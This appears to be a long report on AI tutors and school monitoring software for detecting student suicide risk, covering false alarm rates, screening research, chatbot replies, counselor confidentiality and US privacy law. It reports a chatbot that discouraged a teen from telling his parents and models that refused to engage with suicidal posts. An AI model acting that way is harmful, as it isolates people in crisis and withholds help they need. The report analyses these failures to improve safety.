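False alarms also add up for each student. At 99.9% specificity, a student who sends 500 messages in a year would have about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if every message were equally likely to trigger one. In practice, a student who writes horror stories or jokes about dying will set off far more false alarms than one who only asks about fractions.

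MagicSchool said its new judge cut false alarms to a third but didn't give the starting number, so the drop could be from 27,000 a month to 9,000 or from 270,000 to 90,000. It also didn't give the judge's sensitivity, which is a more serious omission because the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to mark fewer messages and miss more students. The introduction to the interview even includes a promise to explain why precision (positive predictive value) matters more than recall (sensitivity).

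MagicSchool may well have tested its judge properly. It says that it used outside benchmarks and its own user data, and that the judge finds concerning cases accurately. But schools need the results, including the number of alerts, the share that staff judged real, and the number of missed cases in a random sample of conversations that people read in full. MagicSchool could have clinicians read such a sample, as Slingshot AI did with 600 conversations.

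### What districts found with Gaggle

The best public records from schools are about the monitoring software Gaggle, which looks for violence, bullying, drugs and nudity as well as suicide risk. Human reviewers check what it flags before a school gets an alert. According to Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025), its reviewers looked at more than 8.7 million items in the 2024–25 school year and sent 482,203 incidents to districts, dismissing about 94% of what they saw.

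Even after this review, many alerts were mistakes. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press analysis of public records, reports that the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 came from homework. One graduate said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The Lawrence Journal-World reported nearly 190 alerts in the first few weeks after the rollout in late 2023, many of them outside school hours. District officials later adjusted the settings.

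If Lawrence is typical, only about 2% of the items Gaggle's reviewers saw led to an alert that school staff took seriously. This figure is rough because it combines national data with one district's, and because a principal can dismiss a real case by mistake. But it shows how much Gaggle relies on its reviewers to filter items. The companies behind the main AI tutors don't describe any human check before an alert, so their software has to be far more selective than Gaggle's just to send teachers as few alerts.

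The other detailed record comes from Vancouver, Washington, where the school district accidentally gave reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press almost 3,500 unredacted student documents (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'*). Over 1,000 had set off Gaggle's alerts about suicide, and almost 800 had set off alerts about violent threats. Many of the alerts were serious, but others came from an essay about the importance of consent, a silly chat between friends and a short story with a mildly violent scene. Between October 2023 and October 2024, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district. At an arts school it was about one in four, perhaps because its students write more fiction and poetry.

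A 10% alert rate doesn't prove that the software failed, because 14% of high school students in the CDC's survey had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and Vancouver's alerts also covered several other dangers. But nobody knows how well the flagged students overlap with those who needed help.

School officials in several districts believe the software has saved lives. Gaggle, which covers about 6 million students, says it helped save 1,088 students in 2024–25. At the national suicide rate for ages 10 to 19, around 380 of those 6 million would die by suicide in a year. Gaggle may be counting other dangers, such as overdoses and violence. If the figure were all suicides, nearly four times as many of these students would have died without Gaggle as the national rate predicts, which is very hard to believe.

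### Questionnaires miss many students too

A questionnaire avoids some of these errors, such as mistaking a quotation from *Hamlet* for a student's own thoughts, because it asks the student directly. But it has the same problem with rare events, and students can deny having suicidal thoughts.

The Philadelphia study used the PHQ-9M, a depression questionnaire adapted for teenagers, whose ninth question covers thoughts of death or self-harm. Of the young people who attempted suicide within a year, 67.9% had not reported any such thoughts on that question. Only 4.8% of those who reported them nearly every day went on to attempt suicide, and this was the highest positive predictive value of any single answer or screening rule in the study. Tsui and colleagues got better results by combining all 13 questions, including one on past attempts. The combined score ranked a teenager who later attempted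 suicide above one who didn't 80% of the time, compared with 77% for the first nine questions.

Some of those who answered no were probably hiding their thoughts, but many may have answered truthfully and become suicidal later. Half of the attempts came more than 172 days after the questionnaire. This delay is the best argument for passive detection, which can pick up a crisis that starts in March even if the school asked its questions in September.

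The four levels in the Reddit test are based on the Columbia scale, which records suicidal thoughts and past suicidal behavior. Across 13 studies, people with a past attempt recorded on the scale had about 2.8 times the odds of a later attempt compared with people without one. Each additional point on its five-point measure of how severe the thoughts are was associated with about 46% higher odds of an attempt. These associations are real, but they are poor at identifying which individuals will attempt suicide. If 0.4% of students without a past attempt make one in a given year, about 1.1% of students with a past attempt would. The results also varied widely between studies, and most of the patients were in psychiatric emergency care, so the scale may work differently in a ninth-grade classroom.

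None of these studies used both a questionnaire and a scanning tool on the same students, so we don't know which would identify more students at risk. Results from either work better as a reason for a trained person to talk to a student than as a final judgment of the student's risk.

### Students the software misreads or never sees

Companies measure sensitivity only on the messages their software reads, which leaves out students who never write about their feelings or who do so on their own phones. Of the teenagers Common Sense Media surveyed, 12% said they used AI for emotional support. If the same share of the 420 suicidal students in the invented district confided in the school's tutor, that would be about 50 students. Software with 90% sensitivity would flag 45 of them, or 11% of all the students at risk. The true share who confide may be higher, because lonely and struggling children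 seem more likely to turn to AI. But even doubling it would leave almost four in five unnoticed, so an absence of alerts is not evidence that students are all right.

Monitoring can also make students write less. Bryan and Lurye report that Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period, after she learned about Gaggle.

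Errors may also be more common for some groups of students. O'Daffer and colleagues raise the concern that biased algorithms could flag marginalized students more often, but they studied company websites and couldn't measure whether this happens. Dialect could contribute to uneven errors if people who don't speak it label the training messages, since they may read ordinary expressions as threats and miss expressions of distress. Krishnan and colleagues and Nelson and colleagues tested only English, and neither study shows whether a school's software works as well for students who write in African American English or who mix English with Spanish.

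Companies could check whether their alerts are equally accurate for different groups of students. Tsui and colleagues did this for their combined score and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between Black and white patients, or between girls and boys. Companies would need to look at missed students as well as false alarms, because software could flag two groups equally often and still miss more students at risk in one of them.

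Students who have only a school device probably get more false alarms, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone, because it reads more of what they write.

Even an accurate alert can harm LGBTQ students. They are more likely than their peers to have suicidal thoughts and to look for support online, so good software would probably flag them more often. In Vancouver, Gaggle's alerts potentially revealed the sexual orientation or gender identity of at least six students to school staff. The software may have correctly detected distress and still exposed something they weren't ready to tell anyone.

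### Whether a false alarm costs only a conversation

People who defend sensitive software often argue that a missed student could die, while a false alarm leads only to a short conversation. *aipsy-judge* makes a similar case for a detector that leans toward false positives, because a mistaken alert only requires a person to take a second look. The argument has some force. A counselor in Vancouver said alerts let her meet students she might not otherwise have met, and a student who wasn't suicidal may still be glad that someone asked. If every alert led to a private, friendly talk with a counselor, it might be reasonable to accept 958 alerts to find 378 suicidal students.

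Another Vancouver counselor said the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalization cases, or about one for every seven alerts, under a state law that allows forced mental health evaluations. Some of those students may have needed urgent care, though no public information shows how many did. A lawyer quoted by Lurye says many children remember the experience as traumatic.

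The worst published case concerned a suspected threat of violence rather than suicide risk. Gaggle flagged an offensive joke that a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made in a chat on her school account. Police arrested her that morning, and her mother said they strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended. That may be true, but a company can't control what a school does with an alert.

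A false alarm does harm even when nobody overreacts, because an adult has read something private. The district may also keep a copy, as Vancouver did in files that anyone with the link could open. After enough false alarms, a teacher may stop reading alerts carefully, and staff are then more likely to miss a student who is at risk.

So the claim holds only if one trained person talks privately with the student before anyone calls a parent or the police, unless the danger looks immediate. Districts can set that rule themselves, whatever software they buy. In 2023 the school board in Durham, North Carolina, went further and voted to stop using Gaggle, after an advocate told the board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family.

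## Whether asking about suicide does harm, and how a tutor should reply

Anyone who follows up on an alert eventually has to ask the student about suicide, and a tutor could ask the same question. Many adults hesitate to ask because they fear the question will plant the idea in a young person who had never considered it, or revive thoughts that had faded. Doctors call harm caused by a test or treatment an iatrogenic effect. If asking about suicide has this effect, a tutor that asked every student in a district could harm many of them in one morning.

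Many professionals fear that asking about suicide does harm. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of research ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Health Care Providers Face Rising Preteen Suicide Rates* (2025) calls the idea that asking does harm a myth, and reports that doctors still have to reassure parents about it. The evidence mostly supports Pew, though it is narrower than people often assume.

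### The New York trial

The most useful evidence from schools is still *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs* (2005), a trial that Madelyn Gould and colleagues ran between 2002 and 2004. They gave 2,342 students in six New York State high schools two surveys, two days apart. They randomly assigned classes so that the first survey included questions about suicidal thoughts and behavior for 1,172 students and left them out for the other 1,170. The second survey asked both groups about suicidal thoughts.

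On that second survey, 4.7% of the students who had already seen the questions reported suicidal ideation, compared with 3.9% of those who hadn't. If the questions had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time (P = .49). Distress also looked similar in both groups. On a mood scale where students' scores typically varied by nine or ten points, the groups differed by 0.4 points, both right after the first survey and two days later.

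The researchers looked separately at students with depression symptoms, substance use problems or a past suicide attempt, who might seem the most vulnerable to such questions. Among students with depression symptoms, those who got the questions were less distressed than those who didn't (P = .01). Among students with a past attempt, those who got the questions were less suicidal (P = .02). Perhaps they were relieved that someone had finally asked, although researchers who examine several subgroups sometimes find a difference by chance.

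The trial can't rule out a small harm. Its P value implies that the true effect could be anywhere from roughly 1.5 percentage points fewer students with suicidal thoughts to 3 points more, which would be 30 more students in a school of 1,000. The trial also can't show slower effects, because after the second survey both groups had seen the questions and there was no unexposed group left for comparison.

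### Later studies

Three reviews have since pooled the research. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (DeCou and Schumann, 2018) combined 13 articles and found no significant harm from asking about suicide.

*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found slight benefits from asking. Suicidal thoughts fell by 0.13 standard deviations (g = −0.13), a shift too small to notice in any one person. The odds of suicidal behavior fell by more than a quarter (odds ratio 0.714). Taken literally, that would cut a 6% yearly rate of attempts to about 4.4%, which seems too large an effect for a few questions on a form. Adolescents' suicidal thoughts fell nearly twice as much as adults', but those figures compare the same people before and after, and people often join studies when they feel bad and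 then improve on their own.

In a stricter test, Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people whom researchers had asked about suicide with people they hadn't asked. They found no significant effect on suicidal behavior, self-injury or distress, but called for more good trials before drawing firm conclusions. The three reviews probably share many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Overall, the evidence that asking does no harm looks fairly good, though the evidence that it helps by itself looks weak.

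In a British trial, *Impact of screening for risk of suicide* (2011), Crawford and colleagues recruited 443 patients with signs of depression from four general practices and randomly chose which of them to ask about suicidal thoughts straight away. The rest got questions about health and lifestyle. Ten to 14 days later, those asked about suicidal thoughts had slightly lower odds of feeling that life was not worth living (odds ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.18), though an 18% increase in the odds is still possible. The patients' average age was 48, and none was younger than 16.

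Much younger children might be more suggestible. For a year, Laura Hennefield and colleagues sent short questionnaires by text or email to 192 children aged 8 to 12 in Missouri, weekly to the 124 with a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior and monthly to the other 68. According to National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*, 7% of the weekly group's questionnaires and 1.6% of the monthly group's showed suicidal thoughts. Children in the weekly group did not become more likely to report suicidal thoughts as the year went on.

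The monthly group's result is a little less reassuring. The odds of a positive answer rose by about 4% with each step through the year, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = .067). But if 68 children completed about three-quarters of their questionnaires, the 1.6% of answers that were positive come to only about ten, too few to show a trend either way. Kyriakopoulos, Papadaki and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical research updates*, add that the study had no control group and did not measure suicide attempts. The researchers themselves "want to be careful about claiming no risk", a more cautious position than the National Elf Service's headline.

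Two smaller studies fit the same pattern. UNC Health's *UNC research uncovers ways to address early suicidal thoughts in children* (2025) describes a study in which a few young children showed brief curiosity or mild changes in behavior after an interview about death and suicide, but the researchers saw no lasting distress. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, researchers in China asked 83 outpatients with mood disorders (average age 21) about suicidal thoughts three times a day, typically for two weeks. The thoughts eased on average, but the change varied from person to person, and a few people may have gotten worse.

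### What the studies leave open

Most of this research followed people for days or weeks. The participants had agreed to be studied, and researchers stood ready to help anyone who reported suicidal thoughts. None of these studies tested the effect of asking a student the same question between two algebra problems, at home with nobody nearby.

The evidence on adolescents is also thin, despite the number of reviews. *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents*, which summarizes earlier reviews, found only two studies of harm from screening teenagers, with 2,650 participants, and rated the certainty of their evidence very low. It relied on a 2013 review, so it leaves out newer studies, but most of those involved adults, young children or psychiatric patients.

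No published trial seems to have compared students whom a chatbot asked about suicide with students it didn't ask. In the nearest study, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) gave adult users of a mental health chatbot called Sona a depression questionnaire that includes a question on thoughts of death or self-harm. The app displayed it as a fixed form, and the language model didn't choose, word or score the questions. Of 624 people in the first group, 81 (13%) reported such thoughts. Clinicians tried to phone them after 11 minutes on average but reached only 25. In a second group, where clinicians could also send text messages, they reached 73 of the 172 people who set off an alert.

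Of the 56 people in the first group whom the clinicians never reached, 48 later talked to the chatbot again, so the question and the missed call didn't drive most of them away. Nobody knows how they were doing, and without a comparison group the study can't show whether the question helped or hurt. The researchers also interviewed seven people who had set off alerts. They appreciated the contact but were surprised by it, including some who remembered the app's warning that a clinician might call. A school that adds a line about monitoring to its terms of use should expect students to be at least as surprised.

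Other researchers have had a language model ask the questions. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, had a chatbot deliver the same depression questionnaire by text or voice to 132 adults. Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, built a chatbot that carries out a full suicide risk assessment within a supportive conversation. It completed the assessment most of the time, but they tested it only in simulated conversations because they wanted to know how well it worked before anyone used it with people in danger. That order was sensible, and schools haven't yet reached the stage of using such a chatbot with people in danger.

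A screening result could also harm students, who might start to think of themselves as "at risk" or feel that a form has summed them up wrongly. No study appears to have measured these effects directly. The National Elf Service cites interviews in which young people called risk assessment tools inflexible and said a result that didn't match their experience could invalidate their feelings. Danzo, Abler and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding adolescents' perspectives on suicide risk screening in primary care*, note that little is known about how adolescents feel about screening.

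Some well-meant school programs make some students worse. The *Scoping review* of potential harm from school group mental health programs lists one in which children eligible for free school meals became more depressed and anxious than similar children who didn't take part (g = 0.25). Those programs taught lessons over many sessions, so they are poor evidence about whether asking a single question about suicide does harm. But they show that researchers need to check for harm in particular groups of students as well as on average.

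### When the chat goes silent

When a student has typed that they don't want to live, even saying nothing is a response.

Skill Struck's chatbot stops responding on the topic after a student sends a message about self-harm, but the student can keep using it for other things. It will still help with an essay while not responding to a sentence about wanting to die. If the school hasn't turned on email alerts, possibly nobody will respond. A student who gets this treatment hasn't done anything wrong, since the software does it to everyone. A trusted adult or a counselor at 988 will answer.

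A chatbot that stays silent avoids the risk of giving a dangerous reply, but a student who has just found the courage to mention suicide may take the silence to mean that the subject is forbidden.

Some language models refuse to discuss suicidal thoughts even when they haven't been told to. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Most of the models almost never refused to engage, but Phi-4-mini refused with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on their source. In the two models that refused most, the researchers used examples unrelated to suicide to find a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing harmful requests. The same pattern predicted which posts about suicide would be refused, so the models seem to respond to a person in distress somewhat as they would to a person asking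 for help with a crime.

When the researchers suppressed the pattern, outright refusals of posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people fell below 1%. But the share of replies with at least one safety problem, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving wrong information, rose from 45% to 71% in one model and from 48% to 72% in the other.

### When the chat shows a crisis number

A fixed message with a crisis number is safer than no reply, and its wording stays the same. It may also be more accurate than a message the chatbot writes. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources, but often with incorrect details. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, none of the 29 met the testers' standard for an adequate response. A developer can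 avoid wrong numbers by having software insert a checked one, whatever the language model writes around it.

People who are given a crisis line number may not call it. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to contact one. About a third had chosen AI because they feared being judged, and about a third because they couldn't reach a professional or a friend at the time. Zuromski and colleagues note that none reported calling a crisis line after a chatbot suggested it, and that some found the suggestion itself distressing.

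Ajmani and colleagues surveyed only adults who had used AI in a crisis, so their respondents probably like helplines less than most people do. Still, a student who chose an AI tutor to avoid talking to a stranger has an obvious reason to ignore a message telling them to call one. Even Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the helpline Crisis Text Line, say that giving only a phone number is not enough.

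One suggested improvement is for the chatbot to ask why a student is reluctant to contact a crisis service, and then answer the worry. Programs that do this without a chatbot have shown promise in getting more people to use a crisis service. A second suggestion is for the chatbot to connect the student directly to a human counselor, so that the student doesn't have to start again with someone new. Nobody has tested whether either works when a chatbot does it with young people.

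### When the chat is warm

General-purpose chatbots are now fairly good at sounding kind. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), a researcher posed as a teenager in trouble to 25 chatbots, using scripts about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. Two pediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them. General assistants got the top rating for empathy in 93% of conversations and referred the teenager to specific help in 73%. For companion chatbots, designed for friendship or romance, the figures were 42% and 11%. The tests were run in the first half of 2025, and newer models respond better to explicit statements, according to Zuromski and colleagues.

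Kindness alone isn't enough. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists criticized seven chatbots for failing to give clear directions or assess the danger in a crisis. Only three gave a specific phone number, and two of those gave it two messages after the user had mentioned suicidal thoughts. Language models may also be poor judges of such replies. Zuromski and colleagues describe research in which chatbots rated as appropriate warm-sounding replies that suicide experts considered clinically wrong.

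In the worst case, a warm chatbot takes the place of other people. Zuromski and colleagues, citing the foundation named after Adam Raine, write that the chatbot he confided in discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. They also worry that a young person may feel supported enough by a chatbot to put off getting help. Adults, too, can turn to a chatbot instead of other people. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend.

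So a tutor needs to be warm and also steer the student toward a person. Ajmani and colleagues describe this as a bridge. The approach suits a school tutor well because the school can supply the name and room number of someone in the building.

Developers can't assume that a model will refer students to human help in every setting. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 840 short statements about symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity. Referrals to human help rose sharply once a statement mentioned even a mild symptom. As symptoms got worse, some models referred people more often and others didn't. Telling the models to play a fictional character cut referrals substantially, which matters for any school whose tutor plays characters such as Juliet or Abraham Lincoln.

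### Giving the model a script

Labeling the themes of a post for a model is less useful than telling the model how to reply. When Goel and colleagues labeled each post with its themes of suicide or self-harm, four of the eight models gave significantly worse replies to the Reddit posts, and none gave significantly better ones. The new mistakes included irrelevant resources and unwarranted advice to call emergency services. School tools that pass a "self-harm" label from the detector to the chatbot without further instructions might have the same problem.

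The researchers also gave the models a protocol that clinicians had helped to write. It sorts messages into three levels of concern. At the highest level, the model puts immediate safety, crisis resources and contact with trusted people first. At the middle level, it acknowledges the person's feelings, asks directly about safety and encourages them to seek support. At the lowest, it responds with empathy and doesn't escalate. This table shows how often replies had at least one safety problem, from the best model to the worst:

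| Posts | No label or protocol | Label and protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit forum for suicidal people | 18–64% | 2–3% |
| Social media posts labeled for self-harm | 13–46% | 3–6% |
| Posts on X about self-harm | 15–24% | 2–7% |

The protocol alone did nearly as well as the protocol with labels. The improvement is large, but the same team adapted the checklist for scoring replies, and another language model did the scoring, so the replies may be better at satisfying the checklist than at helping a person. Each test also used a single post with no further conversation, and the posts came from social media rather than from students. Even so, a developer can add a page of instructions in an afternoon, and I see little reason not to.

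### A question for every student

Fear of planting the idea isn't a good enough reason to forbid a tutor from asking every student about suicide. The New York trial tested a similar practice with a paper survey, and later research has found little to contradict its results. The stronger objections are that nobody has tested having a chatbot ask, and that asking does little good unless someone can help the students who say yes.

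A school that wanted to try it could stay close to what researchers have tested. The language model would give a fixed questionnaire without improvising, at a set time in school hours when a counselor is free. The school would tell students beforehand who will see their answers. Sona's developers did some of this with adults by offering their questionnaire only when clinicians were on duty. A district could also copy the New York design by randomly assigning classes to start this term or next, but follow both groups for months instead of two days. Asking the questions in the middle of a lesson would be a poor choice because students would have no warning and no privacy from whoever is sitting next to them.

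### A question for one student

The evidence for asking is more persuasive when a student has already hinted at suicidal thoughts. A tutor can hardly plant an idea the student has just expressed, and in the New York trial even the students at highest risk did no worse after the questions. Clinicians who hear such a hint are supposed to ask how serious it is. Chatbots also struggle most with hints, especially when a student spreads them over several messages, and one plain question can resolve much of the uncertainty. Sona has instructions to ask one when several indirect signs appear together, such as hopelessness and a feeling of being a burden.

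A good reply might be: "That sounds really painful, and thank you for telling me. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" The same message can give the 988 number and the name of a school counselor, so that a student who leaves without answering has still seen them. The tutor should also tell students truthfully who may read the chat, since some will hold back if they fear being reported.

If the tutor asks about suicide because it misread a line from a short story, the student can say so, which means a mistaken question does much less harm than a mistaken alert. But a "no" from a student who seemed to be talking about themselves shouldn't be treated as conclusive, just as it isn't on a questionnaire. The tutor should accept the answer without arguing, leave the crisis line number and the counselor's name on the screen, and let a trained person decide whether to check in.

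## What confidentiality students are owed and whom schools must tell

A student who tells a school counselor about suicidal thoughts can expect the counselor to tell other adults and to follow rules about how. Counselors and doctors developed these rules because teenagers need someone they can talk to privately and parents need to know when their child is in danger. An alert from an AI tutor can reach the same adults without most of these rules being followed.

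### How counselors and doctors break a confidence

What a student tells a counselor is private by default. According to the American School Counselor Association's *The School Counselor and Confidentiality* (2024), a counselor's main duty of confidentiality is to the student, but counselors must balance it against parents' legal right to guide their children.

The counselor then explains the limits of confidentiality, meaning when they will share what a student tells them. In its *ASCA Ethical Standards for School Counselors*, last revised in 2022, the American School Counselor Association asks counselors to do this in words that suit the student's age and in several places, such as handbooks, classroom lessons and private talks. The American Counseling Association wants its members to repeat the limits throughout counseling, since students may forget them.

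The main exception to confidentiality is serious and foreseeable harm to the student or someone else. What counts as serious and foreseeable depends on the student's age and the kind of harm, and counselors who are unsure are supposed to ask colleagues. They have less discretion over suicide risk, which the school counselors' code requires them to report to parents even if the danger seems fairly remote, because parents can't act on a risk they don't know about. The code also warns counselors not to reassure parents that the risk is low, because students may play down their thoughts to avoid a call home.

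Where possible, the young person hears about the disclosure before it happens. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Have a Conversation With Your Patient About Suicide Risk* advises doctors to explain why a parent needs to know and let the patient choose how to tell them. Either the doctor or the patient can tell the parent, with or without the other in the room. The doctor can also rehearse the wording and ask the patient whether it sounds right. If the patient is afraid of getting into trouble, the doctor talks to the parent separately to see how they react and whether they can keep their child safe.

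The counselor tells as few people as possible and uses the least intrusive method. The school counselors' code calls for sharing suicidal ideation by phone or in person, rather than in an email or a note in the student's file. The National Association of School Psychologists' code similarly limits sharing to people with a legitimate need to know.

Pediatricians are supposed to tell teenagers that their conversations are private unless someone's *immediate* safety is at risk, but they are also supposed to notify parents whenever they detect suicide risk. A 14-year-old who admits to a passing wish to be dead could fairly feel misled when the pediatrician tells their parents. An AI tutor's privacy notice should describe what the school will actually do, even if a vaguer promise sounds kinder.

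### An AI tutor by the same standard

Set beside that norm, the typical school AI tutor looks like this:

| Step | Counselor or doctor | Typical school AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the limits | In person, before a private talk | A general notice that adults can see chats, or nothing in the chat itself |
| Deciding to tell someone | A trained person who has talked with the student | Software that has read the student's text |
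| Involving the student | A say in who tells the parent, and how | No say |
| Choosing what to share | The risk and what the parent needs to do | Often the student's name and the whole chat |
| Passing it on | By phone or in person | Usually by email |

The need for speed justifies some of this, because a counselor can't talk with a student first if no counselor knows the student may be at risk. But a fast alert doesn't have to go to the student's algebra teacher or link to the entire conversation. A tool could email one trained person that an urgent message is waiting and show the rest only after that person logs in. That person could then talk with the student before anyone calls home, which would restore most of what the alert skipped.

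Under their professional code, school counselors should argue against any alert tool that school staff have to monitor constantly. The American School Counselor Association's *Ethics FAQs* also advise sending alerts from monitoring software straight to parents instead of to the school, partly because a school that receives them may be liable for what happens next.

Sending alerts straight to parents would solve the school's problem but leave students worse off. Parents would get every false alarm unfiltered, so in the invented district of 10,000 students, 958 families would get an email wrongly suggesting that their child was suicidal. This also fits badly with the association's own code, under which counselors notify parents only after careful deliberation and consultation. And it could endanger students whose parents cause their distress.

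### Whether a monitored chat breaks a confidence

Defenders of alerts can answer that none of these rules apply to an AI tutor when students know adults can read their conversations. Counselors owe students an explanation for breaking confidentiality because they promised it, and these students were promised no privacy. Similarly, few people would say that a teacher betrays a student by acting on a worrying essay.

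This is right only if students know that their chats may be shared. A 13-year-old learns very little from a line in a form that a parent accepted in August. Even Sona's adult users were surprised when a clinician called, despite the app's warning. A chatbot that answers at midnight with "thank you for telling me" also feels private, whatever is in the terms of use. If the developer designs it to sound like a confidant, the school can't rely entirely on the small print to correct that impression.

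Students can decide not to visit the counselor, but they often can't refuse to use the tutor, because they may need it to finish their homework. In that case, telling them that adults can read the chat warns them, but it would be a stretch to say they consented.

Even a perfect warning to students that their chats may be shared would settle only whether the school may tell someone. It wouldn't justify telling six teachers when one counselor is enough, sending the whole chat when one sentence is enough, or letting a student find out from an angry parent. Students who were never promised secrecy still have a reasonable claim to some care in how the school shares the information.

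A useful notice would be short, appear in the chat, and name a person. It could read, "Adults at your school can read this chat. If you write about hurting yourself, I'll let Ms. Ortiz, the counselor, know, and she'll come and talk with you." The tutor should show it when a student first logs in and again when self-harm comes up. If Ms. Ortiz won't find out until Monday, the notice has to include that and the 988 number.

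### What US records law allows

School staff sometimes worry that the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) forbids them to tell anyone about a student's suicide risk. FERPA covers schools that receive money from the Department of Education. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026) explains that the law regulates how these schools handle student records, including mental health records. It gives parents the right to see their child's records and generally stops schools from showing them to outsiders without a parent's consent.

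FERPA almost never prevents a school from telling parents about an alert if the student is under 18. It also doesn't stop a counselor from reading the alert, since staff with a legitimate educational interest can see records without consent. A school needs a further exception only to tell outsiders, such as a hospital, a mobile crisis team or a child protection agency.

That exception covers health and safety emergencies. Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *What conditions apply to disclosure of information in health and safety emergencies?*, a school that finds an "articulable and significant threat" to a student or anyone else may inform anyone who needs to know to protect them. If the school had a rational basis for its decision at the time, the U.S. Department of Education won't second-guess it. A threat of serious harm to the student counts, according to the department's *What does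 “articulable and significant threat” mean?*

FERPA's health or safety emergency exception applies only when an emergency is actual, impending or imminent, and it ends when the emergency does, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *When is it permissible to utilize FERPA’s health or safety emergency exception*. A student's suicide plan for tonight clearly qualifies, but a comment from October that life feels pointless probably doesn't, so the school would need a parent's consent to send that chat to an outside therapist. The exception also doesn't let schools routinely send the police every flagged chat.

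FERPA allows schools to share information about students but mostly doesn't require it. The State of California (2026) argues in a lawsuit against the department that the law requires schools to show parents records when they ask, not to volunteer the information. That case is about students' gender identity, but the distinction also matters for suicide risk. A school that doesn't tell parents their child is suicidal may be breaking a state law or a professional code, but probably not FERPA.

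Parents who ask for the chats will probably get them. The U.S. Department of Education considers nearly all information directly related to a student part of the student's education record. One of the few exceptions is for notes a counselor keeps as a memory aid and shares with nobody. A tutor's transcript can't qualify, because the company stores it and staff can open it. So a student has less privacy from their parents when typing to the tutor than when talking to a school counselor, though many students would guess the opposite.

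The federal government is also pushing for more access to student records. *The Federal Update* (The Bruman Group, 2026) reports that the Education Department plans new rules, which will probably define education records more broadly, and that it is concerned about student information held by outside services. *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents* (Lumpkin, 2026) describes a new legal opinion that FERPA requires schools to give parents those records on request. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts.

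### When parents must agree first

Under a second federal law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA), schools must get a parent's written consent before requiring a child to take part in a "survey, analysis, or evaluation" that reveals information about any of eight sensitive subjects, including mental or psychological problems. For voluntary surveys, schools have generally notified parents and let them opt their children out.

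The department narrowed that second option on August 26, 2026. K-12 Dive reports that the department now treats every mental health screening as required, even one that a school calls optional, reasoning that students feel they can't say no to an adult in authority. An opt-out letter is therefore no longer enough. The department also applies the law even when federal money didn't pay for the survey, which EducationCounsel (2026), an education law and policy group, calls a departure from the usual reading. A month earlier, the U.S. Department of Education (2026) had described the law as giving parents notice and a right to opt out.

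The letter is the department's interpretation, and courts may not accept it. The Justice Department sued the public schools of Kansas City, Kansas, on September 1 in a case that will probably test parts of it. Until a court rules, a district that wants its tutor to ask every ninth grader about suicide should assume it needs a signed parental form for each one. Students whose parents don't return the form won't get the questions, including some whose parents aren't paying attention.

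Whether the law covers passive detection is much less clear. A program that scans every essay and marks students as possibly suicidal could reasonably count as an "analysis" that reveals psychological problems. But the August letter concerns questions that adults put to students, and its argument about pressure from authority hardly applies to software that asks nothing. A tutor that asks one student about their safety after a worrying message seems the least likely to need a form.

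Once a state screening tool is available, Illinois districts will have to offer students in grades 3 to 12 a mental health screening every year, starting in 2027–28. According to Franczek's *ISBE and U.S. Department of Education Guidance on Student Mental Health Screenings*, the state's guidance treats agreeing to take a screening as legally distinct from agreeing to let the school store, disclose or act on the results. Schools often combine these two kinds of permission, but they could separate them for AI tutors too. A parent who agrees to a child getting help with fractions hasn't clearly agreed to a permanent file of flagged messages.

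### When a school has a duty to act

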